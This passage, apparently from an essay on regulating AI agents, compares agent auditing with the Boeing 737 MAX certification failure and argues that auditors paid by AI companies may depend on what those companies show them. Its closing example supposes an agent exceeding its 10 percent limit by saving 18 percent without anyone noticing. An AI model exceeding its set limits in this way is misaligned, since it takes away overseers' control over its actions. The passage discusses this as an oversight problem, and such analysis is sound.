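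Certification has failed when a manufacturer under competitive pressure supplied much of the evidence. Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo and gave it software that could push the nose down on a reading from a single sensor. The US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and didn't fully understand how powerful the software had become. Two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide in March 2019. Auditors whom AI companies choose and pay could similarly depend on what the companies show them.

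Aviation regulators also have two advantages that agent regulators would lack. Aircraft designs change slowly, and each significant change needs approval, whereas a developer can alter an agent's target in seconds. Crashes are also impossible to overlook. If an agent with a 10 percent limit saved 18 percent instead, no visible damage would prompt an investigation, and the hospital's finance director might welcome the extra savings.
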